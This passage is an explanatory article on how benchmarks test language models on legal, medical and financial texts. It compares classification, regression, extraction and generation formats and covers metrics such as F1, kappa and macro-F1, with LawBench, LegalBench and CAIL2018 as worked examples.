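# Classification, Regression, Extraction and Generation Tasks as Tests of Language Models on Professional Texts

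## The five task formats and why benchmarks use them

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with stored answers and a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare models on the same work. Many benchmarks now use professional texts, such as court judgments, contracts, patient records and company filings. Their questions cover whole professions, but the answers take only five forms: the model picks one label from a list, picks several, gives a number, extracts part of the document, or writes free text. The form of the answer determines whether a program can score it and which mistakes lower the score. It also limits what researchers can conclude about professional skill from a high score. *LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses all five forms in one test of Chinese law, which makes it a convenient case to study.

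### One judgment, five test items

Here is a short court judgment, invented for illustration.

> On the night of 3 March the defendant, Chen, forced the back door of a repair shop and took two mobile phones and a laptop belonging to the owner, Zhao. The goods were worth 6,400 yuan. When a guard stopped Chen in the street, Chen showed a home-made police identity card and walked away. Chen later returned the laptop. The court convicts Chen of theft and of forging an identity document, and sentences Chen to 14 months in prison.

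A test writer can hold back the last sentence, show a model the rest, and ask five different questions.

| Question to the model | Task format | Gold answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is this a criminal, family, employment, contract or traffic case? | Single-label classification | Criminal |
| Which of these 20 charges apply? | Multi-label classification | Theft; forging an identity document |
| How many months in prison will Chen get? | Regression | 14 |
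| Who is the victim, and what did Chen steal? | Extraction | Zhao; two mobile phones, a laptop |
| What should Chen do before sentencing? | Generation | A lawyer's letter of advice |

A task format is the kind of answer a test item requires. In single-label classification, the model chooses exactly one category from a fixed list. Multiple choice is a special case in which the options usually change from question to question. In multi-label classification, the model chooses every category that applies, without being told how many there are. Regression means predicting a quantity, and closer predictions are better. For Chen, 15 months is a better answer than 40. Extraction means returning content from the document, either as passages or as values for named fields such as "victim". Generation means writing free text for which many different answers can be correct. Every format except generation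 is closed, meaning that the list, the number scale or the document limits what can count as an answer.

The gold answer is the answer the benchmark treats as correct, and its authority varies by task. "Zhao" is a fact stated in the text. One court chose the 14 months, and another might have chosen 12. The lawyer's letter is one of many possible good letters, so a model can write a completely different one and still advise Chen well.

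A metric is the rule that turns the model's answer and the gold answer into a number. The task format narrows the choice of metric but doesn't determine it. For example, if the gold answer for the prison term is 14, a benchmark builder could score the model's answer by its distance from 14, or give a point for exactly 14 and nothing for anything else.

The output format, which is separate from the task format, is the form in which the model must write its answer. For example, "14", "one year and two months" and a line of JSON (a text notation for named fields) can all express the same prediction. Benchmark builders prescribe an output format so that a program can find the answer in the reply. Fei and colleagues, for instance, instruct the model to give the prison term in months, between a bracketed heading and a marker that closes the answer. A model that gets the law right may still lose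 the point if its layout is wrong, so these scores partly measure how well the model follows instructions as well as its legal skill.

The model receives each item as a prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only the instruction and the case. A one-shot prompt adds one solved example, here another judgment with its correct answer, and a few-shot prompt adds several. Fei and colleagues tested every model with zero-shot and one-shot prompts, drawing the single example at random from outside the test set. An example shows the model the required output format as well as the task, so an improvement from zero-shot to one-shot doesn't necessarily mean that the model understood the law better.

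### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a model names three charges for Chen: theft, robbery and forging an identity document. The gold answer has two. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, here 2 out of 3, or 0.67. Recall is the share of the correct answers that the model gave, here 2 out of 2, or 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 1 / 1.67 = 0.80

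F1 uses the harmonic mean because it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A model that named all 20 charges on the list would have perfect recall but a precision of 2 out of 20. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, but the F1 is 0.18. A model that named only theft would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67.

The same arithmetic works for extraction, with filled fields in place of charges. For single-label items, if the model gives exactly one answer per item, precision and recall over the whole test both equal accuracy, the share of items it got right. Prison terms and letters of advice need other metrics, because counting exact matches ignores the size of an error in months and is almost useless for judging a letter.

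### From answer keys to prompts

Precision and recall came from information retrieval, the study of search. They came to be used in document reading through the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of evaluations that a US Navy laboratory began in 1987 with support from the defence research agency DARPA. Grishman and Sundheim's *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation* describes how each research group built a system using sample messages, then ran it unchanged on new messages shortly before the conference. The organisers compared the output with an answer key prepared by hand.

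At the first conference, in 1987, each group chose its own way of recording the information, and there was no formal evaluation. By the second, in 1989, every group was filling in the same ten-slot template about naval sightings and engagements, and the organisers had worked out recall and precision measures to score the results. The shared template and scoring probably arrived together because a program can only compare answers in the same format.

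The third conference, in 1991, used reports of terrorist incidents and a template with 18 slots. One sample report is about the kidnapping of a Colombian senator. Its completed template includes a label for the type of incident ("kidnapping"), a number for the human targets (1), and a passage of text for the perpetrators ("three heavily armed men").

Chinchor's *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics* explains how answers were scored at the 1992 conference. Some slots took a value from a finite list, and the program scored all of these by itself, giving partial credit for an answer that was correct but too general. Other slots took a string of text from a potentially infinite set. For these, the program removed certain opening modifiers and compared what remained. When some strings still did not match, it stopped and asked a person how much credit to give. Closed formats are therefore more practical, because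 freer answers take more human time to mark and two human markers may not agree.

Chinchor also gives the general formula behind F1, with a weight β for the importance of recall relative to precision:

F = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, this is F1. With β = 0.5, recall counts half as much as precision, which suits work where a false alarm is worse than an omission.

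Even closed formats can become unwieldy. The 1993 conference used 47 slots for its task on joint ventures, with more than 40 pages of instructions. Most participants spent six months on their systems, and the best overall result was 57% recall and 64% precision. Partly in reaction, the planners of the next conference added a much smaller task, marking the names of people, organisations and places, which they expected systems to do accurately in the near term and in almost any domain. This task, called named-entity recognition, has been a staple of benchmarks ever since. *Twenty-five years of information extraction* (Grishman, 2019) still defines the wider activity as converting unstructured text into a structured database of selected information.

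Classification replaced extraction as the main format in the general benchmarks of the late 2010s. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English tasks and ranked systems on a leaderboard by their average score. Eight are single-label classification tasks, and the ninth is a regression task in which the system rates the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5. The team used only existing datasets because researchers in the field had already accepted them, at least implicitly, as challenging and interesting.

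Wang and colleagues had to convert some of that material to fit a closed format. In one well-known dataset, the original task was to find the passage in a Wikipedia paragraph that answers a question. They turned this into pairs of a question and a sentence, where the system decides only whether the sentence contains the answer and, as they note, no longer has to select the exact answer. They similarly converted a test of what pronouns refer to, and warn that scores on the new version do not correspond systematically to scores on the original.

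The legal counterpart, *LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021), assembled seven existing English datasets, of which four are multi-label, two single-label and one multiple choice. The closed formats have a better justification here than convenience, because professionals already did much of the labelling as part of their jobs. The EU's Publications Office tags every EU law with concepts from a thesaurus called EuroVoc, and the European Court of Human Rights decides which articles of the Convention a state has violated. A benchmark builder who collects these decisions gets a realistic task and a large set of free labels.

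LexGLUE's tasks are only partly realistic, however, because they leave out most of the original categories. LexGLUE keeps 100 of EuroVoc's more than 7,000 concepts, the 100 most frequent of 12,500 categories in a collection of contract clauses, and ten of the Convention's 66 articles. Chalkidis and colleagues disclosed these cuts, which they made to help newcomers and general-purpose models get started. But a professional indexer's skill matters most for rare categories, and a score on the 100 most common ones gives little evidence about performance on the rest.

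LexGLUE was designed for small models that a researcher trains further on thousands of labelled examples for each task. Such a classifier has one output per label and can only answer from the list, whereas a chat model can give any answer. In *ChatGPT may Pass the Bar Exam soon*, Chalkidis (2023) therefore rewrote the items as instructions, each containing a document, a question, the list of possible labels, and a space for the answer. A program then searched the reply for the label names. Running 1,000 items from each of the seven datasets through the March 2023 ChatGPT model cost $26.24 in total, and marking the answers took no lawyer's time.

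Long label lists caused problems in the new setting. Adding eight solved examples to the prompt raised the model's F1 from 41.4 to 64.7 out of 100 on a nine-label task about unfair contract terms, but lowered it from 70.1 to 62.1 on the contract-clause task, which has 100 labels. Chalkidis suspects that eight examples can show only a few of the labels and push the model towards those. This seems plausible, though he did not test it separately. *Enterprise Benchmarks for Large Language Model Evaluation* (2024) reports a related problem with more than 20 classes, where limits on prompt length made it hard to define every class and give an example of each. Longer prompts are possible now, so this problem matters less.

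Benchmarks in medicine and finance also reuse existing datasets. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) has 87 tasks built from 59 sources of real clinical text in nine languages. The tasks include triage, diagnosis, information extraction and billing codes. The gold answers come from the original datasets, some from manual review and some from structured data linked to the patient records. With five examples in the prompt, 91 of 95 models scored higher than with none, a far more consistent improvement than in the LexGLUE experiment. MedS-Bench, the benchmark in *Towards Evaluating and Building Versatile Large Language Models for Medicine* (2024), reuses 28 existing datasets, with the stated aim of going beyond multiple choice.

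*The DRAGON benchmark for clinical NLP* shows how well closed formats can suit a real job. Its 28 tasks use 28,824 clinical reports from five Dutch centres and cover the work of curating research datasets: selecting relevant studies, collecting key measurements and recording outcomes as labels. That work consists of classification, regression and named-entity recognition, and text generation is deliberately excluded.

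The five formats fit financial work less closely. *FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 tasks with 36 datasets, many of them older collections that domain experts rewrote as prompts. More than 20 of the datasets require a label, and only three require free text, two for summaries and one for long answers about EU financial regulation. Forecasting appears as a choice between a rising and a falling share price, which reduces a quantity to one of two labels, so a fall of a tenth of a percent gets the same label as a crash. One task, stock trading, falls outside all five formats because its metrics include the returns that the model's trades would have earned. Analysts classify and extract information, but they also write a great deal, and *FinBen* gives writing little weight.

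### The design of LawBench

LawBench has 20 tasks with about 500 test items each, a size Fei and colleagues chose with testing time in mind. They collected the items themselves for two tasks, article recitation and public consultation, and sampled most of the rest from existing sources. Eleven tasks come from two series of Chinese legal AI competitions, and two from a dataset of questions from China's National Judicial Examination. The other sources include an online collection of marital disputes and a set of scenarios ChatGPT wrote from legal provisions. Every task except public consultation keeps the metric officially used for its source. LawBench therefore took its formats and metrics largely from its sources.

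In the first version of the benchmark, Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) wanted to test the skills that legal work requires in practice, since a model that passes a bar exam may still do badly at realistic tasks. They used the most recent version of each dataset and wrote clear instructions about the answer format. They left out tasks such as finding similar past cases because the documents were too long for most models of the time.

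The team adapted the data to fit the formats. From the examination questions on basic legal knowledge, they kept only those with a single right option, which made the answers easier to locate. They turned the task of matching a plaintiff's claim with the defence argument that disputes it into a multiple-choice question with five options. They also drew several tasks from one large collection of criminal cases, asking for the applicable articles, then the charges, then the prison term, which is the order judges follow when hearing a case. The invented judgment about Chen was divided into tasks in much the same way.

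Each task has a level as well as a format. The levels come from a taxonomy of learning objectives that the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom and collaborators proposed in 1956: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Fei and colleagues kept only the lowest three because they found the boundaries between the higher ones hard to draw. The table sorts the tasks by format and level, with the metric in brackets.

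| Format | Memorising | Understanding | Applying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-label classification | Legal knowledge questions (accuracy) | Dispute focus (F1); topic of an inquiry (accuracy); argument matching (accuracy) | Case analysis (accuracy) |
| Multi-label classification | – | Marital disputes (F1); event detection (F1) | Articles from case facts (F1); charges (F1) |
| Regression | – | – | Prison term, given the article number (log distance); prison term, given the article text (log distance); criminal damages (accuracy) |
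| Extraction | – | Reading comprehension (token F1); named entities (soft F1); trigger words for events (soft F1) | – |
| Generation | Article recitation (Rouge-L) | Proofreading (F0.5); summarising (Rouge-L) | Article from a scenario (Rouge-L); public consultation (Rouge-L) |

Log distance converts the gap between the predicted and actual prison terms into a score. Token F1 measures how many tokens, or small units of text, two answers share, and soft F1 uses it to give partial credit for phrases that only roughly match. Rouge-L finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. F0.5 is a version of the F-measure that gives precision more weight than recall, which suits proofreading because spoiling a good sentence does more harm than missing an error. All metrics run from 0 to 100, but scores on different metrics are not directly comparable.

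Several LawBench tasks fit their assigned formats poorly. The criminal damages task requires an amount of money but is scored by accuracy, so if the correct answer is 2,094 yuan, a reply of 2,090 scores no higher than a reply of 20. Article recitation is classed as generation, although the only correct answer is the wording of the statute. Under the dispute focus instruction, each sentence has exactly one category, yet the 2023 version lists the task as multi-label and the 2024 version as single-label. Both give F1 as its metric. Each task's instruction and metric are therefore a better guide to interpreting LawBench's results than the name of its format.

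The levels also need careful interpretation. Fei and colleagues assigned each task to a level by the main ability it seemed to require, and they acknowledge that some tasks belong to more than one. The formats are spread unevenly across the levels, with regression only under applying and extraction only under understanding, while half of the memorising level is recitation scored by word overlap. A difference in a model's average between two levels may therefore come from the kind of legal thinking involved or just from the way the answers were marked.

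## Single-label classification: choosing one category

Single-label classification assumes that exactly one category on a list is correct for each text. The categories must therefore cover every text in the test and must not overlap. The shortest possible list has two categories, as in a yes/no question.

The obvious metric is accuracy, which LawBench uses for four of its five single-label tasks. The chance level, or the accuracy of random guessing, is 1/K for K categories, so it is 50% for a yes/no question and 20% for LawBench's five-option argument matching. A score far below chance often means that the scoring program could not parse the replies.

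### When one category is rare

Random guessing is too weak a comparison when one category is much more common than the others. If 20 of 200 contract clauses are unfair to the consumer, a model that always answers "fair" is 90% accurate but never finds an unfair clause.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recall in each category. This model correctly labels all 180 fair clauses and none of the 20 unfair ones, so its balanced accuracy is (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%, the chance level for two categories.

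Cohen's kappa makes a different correction. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed it in 1960 to measure how far two people who label the same items agree beyond coincidence. In a benchmark, the model and the answer key take the place of the two people:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, which equals the accuracy, and p_e is the agreement expected if the model assigned its labels at random but at the same rates. The model answers "fair" every time and 90% of the clauses are fair, so p_e = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9. Kappa is then (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0, whereas a perfect model would score 1.

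Now suppose another model finds 15 of the 20 unfair clauses but also flags 25 of the 180 fair ones.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "fair" | 90% | 50% | 0 |
| Finds 15 of 20, with 25 false alarms | 85% | 81% | 0.42 |

Accuracy ranks the useless model higher, while balanced accuracy and kappa rank it lower. Both of these metrics also have weaknesses. The other model's balanced accuracy is 81% even though 25 of its 40 warnings are false alarms. Kappa depends on the mix of categories, so kappas from datasets with different mixes are hard to compare. If half the clauses were unfair and the model had the same recall in each category, its kappa would be 0.61 instead of 0.42.

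The problem also occurs with real models. In *UA-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) gave 11 models the facts of 800 Ukrainian court cases and asked which of six outcomes the court reached. The court had granted the claim in 61% of the cases. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3 had the highest zero-shot accuracy, 62.3%, but it recognised 97% of the granted claims and none of the guilty verdicts. Its macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, was only 22.7%, the lowest of the seven larger models. Amazon's Nova Pro had a macro-F1 of 39.4% and recognised 86% of the guilty verdicts. All seven scored above 96% on another task in the benchmark, sorting decisions into civil, criminal, commercial and administrative. Both tasks are single-label classification, so one can infer little about a task's difficulty from its format.

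### LegalBench

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known collection of closed legal tasks in English. It contains 162 tasks from 36 collections of text, with an average of 563 items per task. An open call in August 2022 invited lawyers and legal scholars to contribute tasks that were practically useful or tested an interesting skill. Some tasks rework published datasets. Others use data that legal scholars had coded by hand for their own research and never released, and the contributors wrote the rest for the benchmark.

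The tasks follow a scheme that American lawyers use to describe their reasoning: spotting the issue, recalling the rule, applying it to the facts, and reaching a conclusion. Guha and colleagues added interpretation and rhetorical understanding, which do not fit neatly into those steps.

| Type of reasoning | Tasks | Example | Answer in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue-spotting | 17 | Does this forum post discuss public benefits? | Yes or no |
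| Rule-recall | 5 | What are the four requirements for class certification? | Free text |
| Rule-conclusion | 12 | Does commercial code or common law govern this contract? | One of two labels |
| Rule-application | The same 12 | The same question, with an explanation | Free text |
| Interpretation | 118 | Does this clause give a right to audit the other party? | Yes or no |
| Rhetorical understanding | 10 | Does this sentence define a term? | Yes or no |

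LegalBench tests various types of reasoning, but most of its tasks have similar answer formats. Yes/no or other two-way tasks (112) and multiple-choice tasks (35) together make up 91% of the benchmark. Eight more tasks have longer lists of categories, and only seven are open-ended. The formats are similar partly because some tasks were converted from other formats. For example, 38 tasks use a dataset of contracts in which a system originally had to find the relevant clauses in a long document. In LegalBench, the model receives a single clause and decides whether it is of a certain type, so it no longer has to search.

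Guha and colleagues score classification tasks by balanced accuracy because many have categories of uneven size. They use F1 where an item has several correct answers, and in one tax task they accept any figure within 10% of the true amount. A person with legal training used a written guide to mark the explanations and the answers to open questions about rules.

LegalBench scores still distinguish weak models from strong ones, but they now differ little among the strong models. On Vals AI's leaderboard *LegalBench* (2026), updated on 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led 151 models with 88.56%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon 88.30%. The top 20 models were within 2.9 points of each other, and the top half of the list within 6.5. GPT 4.1, from the spring of 2025, scored slightly higher than the later GPT 5.2. Among the weaker models, GPT 3.5 scored 64.37% and the smallest Llama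 2 model 51.87%. A difference of a point or two near the top is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another for legal work.

The overall LegalBench score also depends heavily on interpretation tasks, which account for 59,611 of the benchmark's 89,485 items, according to *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of language models. In most of these items, a model must recognise something in a short passage of a contract or policy.

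### How the wording of labels matters

A model given no solved examples must infer what each category covers from its name and any definition in the prompt. The name can be misleading. In RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents in 16 categories, "budget" also covers cheque stubs and requests for campaign contributions. A model that correctly applies the ordinary meaning of "budget" may still lose points because the dataset uses the word more broadly. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) therefore uses three versions of the prompt: one with names alone, one with dictionary definitions, and one with definitions based on what the annotators put in each category.

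Solved examples can teach such habits. In Ovcharov's Ukrainian benchmark, three examples raised a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model's accuracy at naming the type of judgment from 51.8% to 90.4%. Ovcharov suggests that the examples helped the model recognise the typical wording of each type.

The wording of the question also matters. Guha and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 plain and technical descriptions of five tasks. The plain descriptions did better on four, by up to 21 points of balanced accuracy, and substantially worse on the fifth. Label definitions usually help too, but not only because of their content. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025), correct definitions improved the performance of a small model, Phi-3, by nearly a third on a mental-health task, and slightly incorrect ones still improved it by about a fifth.

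The length of a label can affect the result. Some benchmarks compute the probability the model assigns to each label instead of asking for a written reply. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a long label tends to score lower than a short one. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a correction for this on eight datasets. The correction raised the average macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 30.6 to 46.7 without changing the model.

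Sensitivity to label wording is a practical problem for anyone who buys a system based on its benchmark scores. Benchmarks normally use label names chosen by the dataset's creators, while a law firm or hospital has its own department names, abbreviations and codes. *Label-Wording Augmentation in a Typed-Decision Encoder* (2026) found that training a small classifier on several wordings of each label improved its handling of unfamiliar ordinary words, but not of abbreviations or opaque codes. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) found that scores vary less when the prompt gives clear instructions and lists the permitted labels, so benchmark builders can at least avoid adding to the problem by doing both.

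### The number and quality of wrong options

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question are called distractors. The more distractors a question has, the less a model can gain by guessing. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest will score about 80% with two options per question, 70% with four and 64% with ten.

The quality of the distractors also matters, because a weak one can give the answer away. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) took 11,990 four-option questions from the official exam for Ukraine's appellate court candidates and showed models only the options, without the question. Ovcharov removed the items that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer this way, which left 8,128. GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of those correctly from the options alone, compared with 25% expected by chance. With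 the question visible, it scored 95.8% on a sample of 400.

An exam question about what a child under 14 may do independently shows how a model can choose the correct option without seeing the question. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". Only "minor" matches the Civil Code, so a model that has learned the code's wording can favor that option from the options alone. This takes some legal knowledge, but it doesn't show that the model can answer the question. Lawyers might be able to do the same, but Ovcharov did not test people without the question.

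Better distractors are difficult to write. When Ovcharov replaced the original distractors with the correct answers to other questions, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the question fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, which is below chance, so the options still contained a usable pattern. The four-option questions of LexAM, a benchmark drawn from Swiss law exams, avoided this problem by using options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question. GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% without the question, close to chance.

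### The order of the options

The position of the correct option matters most when a model has little other information. Ovcharov also moved the correct option through all four positions with the question hidden. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 12% of the time when it came first and 65% when it came last. GPT-5.6 chose it around 50% of the time in every position.

*A, B, C, or Stable?* (Hanna and Feng, 2026) measured the effect with the question visible. It tested four small models on 1,140 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of 57 academic and professional subjects, and on 1,172 grade-school science questions from ARC-Challenge. It asked each question several times, rotating the options so that each one appeared once in every position.

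They then calculated two measures of order sensitivity. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the content of the model's chosen option changed between rotations. RStd is the standard deviation of the model's recall across the four positions of the correct answer. It is zero if the model finds correct answers equally often in every position, and rises if the model favours some positions over others.

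| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | MMLU RStd | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate | ARC RStd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 | 95.8% | 6.1% | 0.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 | 94.5% | 8.4% | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 | 89.4% | 14.2% | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 | 77.2% | 30.0% | 2.3 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows why both measures are useful. It had almost no preference for any position on MMLU, yet it changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions, because the changes roughly cancelled out. Similarly, instructing Llama to reason first lowered its RStd from 5.6 to 0.8, but its flip rate, at 53.3%, was not significantly different from before.

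Order therefore affects individual answers much more than overall accuracy. When Hanna and Feng took a majority vote over the rotations, MMLU accuracy rose by 0.3 to 2.8 points, which could still change the ranking of two close models. Order is a greater concern for a person who relies on a single answer, since a different order might have changed it.

Some flips may be random, since a hosted model can give different replies to the same prompt. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) repeats the same order several times and subtracts the flips that occur anyway. Hanna and Feng made only limited checks of this kind. Ovcharov ran 8,128 exam items through Claude Haiku 4.5 twice in the same order and got the same answer to each item both times, so randomness probably explains few of that model's flips.

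These figures may not hold for the strongest models or for every kind of list. One study summarised in *Bits or permutations?* (2026) could detect position bias only in models with roughly 60% to 95% accuracy, and models near the top of the scale make few errors in which it could appear. Label order also seems to matter little in short lists of named categories. In *Maya a1* (2026), a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model changed its answer on at most 2.4% of items when the order of three to five labels changed.

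### What a correct label can show

Single-label classification tests whether a model can tell the given categories apart, which can be a professional skill. In one LegalBench task, the model classifies trademarks by how distinctive they are for their products, using the five categories that US courts recognise. In 2023, GPT-4 made no mistakes on generic names or invented words, but it scored only 70% to 82% on the three categories in between, which are harder to distinguish.

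The format is much less suited to testing whether a model would notice an issue on its own. In most of LegalBench's issue-spotting tasks, the model reads a post from a legal advice forum and decides whether it concerns a named area, such as immigration or housing. A lawyer who reads a client's letter isn't told which area to look for. A firm could ask a model about all 16 areas in turn, which may be enough to direct the letter to the right department, but this wouldn't reveal a problem outside those areas.

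A correct label also does not show that the model had a good reason for it. LegalBench tests both conclusions and explanations on the same 12 tasks. GPT-3.5 averaged 78.0% on conclusions, but only 58.5% of its explanations were free of errors, and 44.2% contained the necessary inferences. For GPT-4, the figures were 89.9%, 82.2% and 79.7%. The comparison is rough because the prompts differed and, for half the tasks, the marker read only a sample of the explanations, but the gap for GPT-3.5 is large.

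In one item, Sophia from Nebraska sues Ava from Washington for $34,000. A federal court can hear such a case only if the parties come from different states and the claim exceeds $75,000. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the court had no jurisdiction, because the amount was too small. It also wrote that the parties failed the other condition "because Sophia and Ava are both from different states", although that fact satisfies the condition. With a claim of $100,000, the same reasoning would have produced the wrong label.

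A single label cannot fully describe a text that fits two categories. Guha and colleagues included only questions with an objectively correct answer in LegalBench, and they acknowledge that it cannot test cases where reasonable people may differ. Such cases are a large part of what clients pay lawyers for. A benchmark builder can leave ambiguous texts out, which makes the test easier than the actual work, or choose one label for each, which penalises a defensible answer.

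The best argument for narrow tasks is that they make errors easier to locate. In LegalBench's hearsay task, a model must decide whether a piece of evidence is an out-of-court statement introduced to prove that what it asserts is true. Guha and colleagues grouped the items by the part of the rule that decides each one.

| Type of evidence | Items | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct that communicates nothing | 19 | 100% | 100% |
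| Statement made in court | 14 | 57% | 93% |
| Standard hearsay | 29 | 97% | 97% |
| Communication without words, such as pointing | 12 | 33% | 75% |
| Statement introduced for another purpose | 20 | 25% | 45% |

GPT-4 got 14 more items right than GPT-3.5, and ten of these involved statements made in court or nonverbal communication. Both models did worst when someone introduced a statement for a purpose other than proving it true. A lawyer can use these results to decide which answers to check, but could not do so with a single mark for a long essay on evidence law. However, the groups are small, and the rise from 33% to 75% represents only five items. The method also depends on careful preparation, because the yes/no answers alone do not show which part of the rule a model got wrong.

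## Multi-label classification: choosing every category that applies

In multi-label classification, the answer is a set of categories, such as Chen's two charges from the list of 20. Random guessing is almost useless because 20 yes/no decisions can produce 2²⁰ different sets, or just over a million, compared with 20 possible answers for a single-label question.

A set of categories can be partly right, so a benchmark builder has to decide how much credit such an answer earns and how to combine the results from many documents. Different choices can give the same answers very different scores.

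### Four ways to score a set

The strictest metric is exact set match, which gives a point only if the model's set is identical to the gold set. The other common metrics use F1, which is easier to handle here in an equivalent form:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is a correct label the model gave, a false alarm is a wrong label it gave, and a miss is a correct label it left out. The model that named theft, robbery and forging an identity document for Chen had two hits and one false alarm, so its F1 is 4/5 = 0.80, as before, and its exact set match is 0.

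The formulas below are for N documents and K labels. H, A and M are the numbers of hits, false alarms and misses for a document i or a label k.

| Metric | Formula | What has equal weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact set match | Documents with exactly the right set / N | Each document |
| Per-document F1 | (1/N) × Σᵢ 2Hᵢ / (2Hᵢ + Aᵢ + Mᵢ) | Each document |
| Micro-F1 | 2ΣH / (2ΣH + ΣA + ΣM) | Each hit, wherever it occurs |
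| Macro-F1 | (1/K) × Σₖ 2Hₖ / (2Hₖ + Aₖ + Mₖ) | Each label on the list |

Suppose a model finds the only charge in a simple case and three of the nine charges in a complicated one, with no false alarms. Its F1 is 1 for the simple case and 0.5 for the complicated one, so its per-document F1 is 0.75. Its micro-F1 is 8/14 = 0.57, because the complicated case contains nine of the ten correct labels.

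Macro-F1 differs from micro-F1 most when some labels are rare. Suppose that out of 100 cases, 90 are theft, 8 are fraud and 2 are forgery. One model answers "theft" for every case. Another labels both forgeries correctly and answers "theft" for the rest.

| | F1 on theft | F1 on fraud | F1 on forgery | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "theft" | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
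| Also finds both forgeries | 0.96 | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

The first model scores well on micro-F1, although it cannot recognise two of the three charges. Macro-F1 reflects this failure, but it is unstable, because getting two more cases right doubled it. Macro-F1 over hundreds of labels can therefore depend heavily on a few documents with rare labels.

### Different averages called "macro-F1"

Researchers use "macro-F1" for at least three different calculations. The formula above averages the labels' F1 scores. *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) instead averages precision and recall over the labels, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) calls this version a "doppelganger" and lists several papers that use it.

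Opitz and Burst showed in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently. For example, suppose 99 of 100 cases are theft and one is fraud, and a model answers "fraud" for the fraud case and for all but one of the thefts. Theft then has perfect precision and a recall of 1/99, while fraud has perfect recall and a precision of 1/99. Each label has an F1 of 0.02, so the average is 0.02. But average precision and average recall are both 0.51, so their harmonic mean is also 0.51, even though the model gets 98 of the 100 cases wrong.

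*ReLMem* (Meng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a language model predicts a patient's medications from earlier hospital visits. It uses the name "macro-F1" for per-document F1 and states this definition in an appendix. With the full patient history, the model's "macro-F1" is 62.2% and its micro-F1 is 63.3%. Neither metric gives rare labels extra weight, so the close scores don't suggest that the model handles rare drug classes about as well as common ones, as they would under the usual definition of macro-F1. The model that always answers "theft", for example, would have a per-document F1 of 0.90.

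### Articles and charges in CAIL2018

The gap between micro-F1 and macro-F1 was large in the Chinese competition that supplied LawBench's article and charge data. Zhong, Xiao and colleagues (2018) report in *Overview of CAIL2018* that the organisers collected 5.7 million criminal documents from a public website of court judgments. Contestants received the facts of a case and predicted the relevant articles of the criminal law, the charges and the prison term. There were 183 possible articles and 202 possible charges, and a case could have several of each.

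The ten most common charges covered over 79% of the cases, and the ten rarest about 0.12%. A random sample of 500 cases, the usual size of a LawBench task, would on average contain less than one case with any of the ten rarest charges. The organisers had removed cases with several defendants. They had also removed the least frequent categories, so the real imbalance is even greater.

They scored articles and charges by the mean of micro-F1 and macro-F1, so a team could not win by mastering theft and ignoring everything rare. On the final test of 35,922 new cases, a leading system had these results:

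| | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles | 0.958 | 0.781 |
| Charges | 0.962 | 0.836 |

Macro-F1 also separated the teams more clearly. Among the 11 teams in the published results, micro-F1 on articles ranged from 0.934 to 0.958 and macro-F1 from 0.717 to 0.781. One team ranked second on charges by macro-F1 but seventh by micro-F1. Many contestants tried to improve performance on the rare categories, for example by showing their models rare cases more often during training. Some charges, such as robbery and theft, were also hard to tell apart because their legal definitions differ in only a few respects.

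### How a language model writes a set

A classifier built for one task usually computes a separate score for each label and returns every label whose score is above a threshold. In a classifier that predicts criminal charges, for example, theft and forgery can both score 0.95. If the classifier misses too many charges, its developer can lower the threshold, which raises recall and usually lowers precision.

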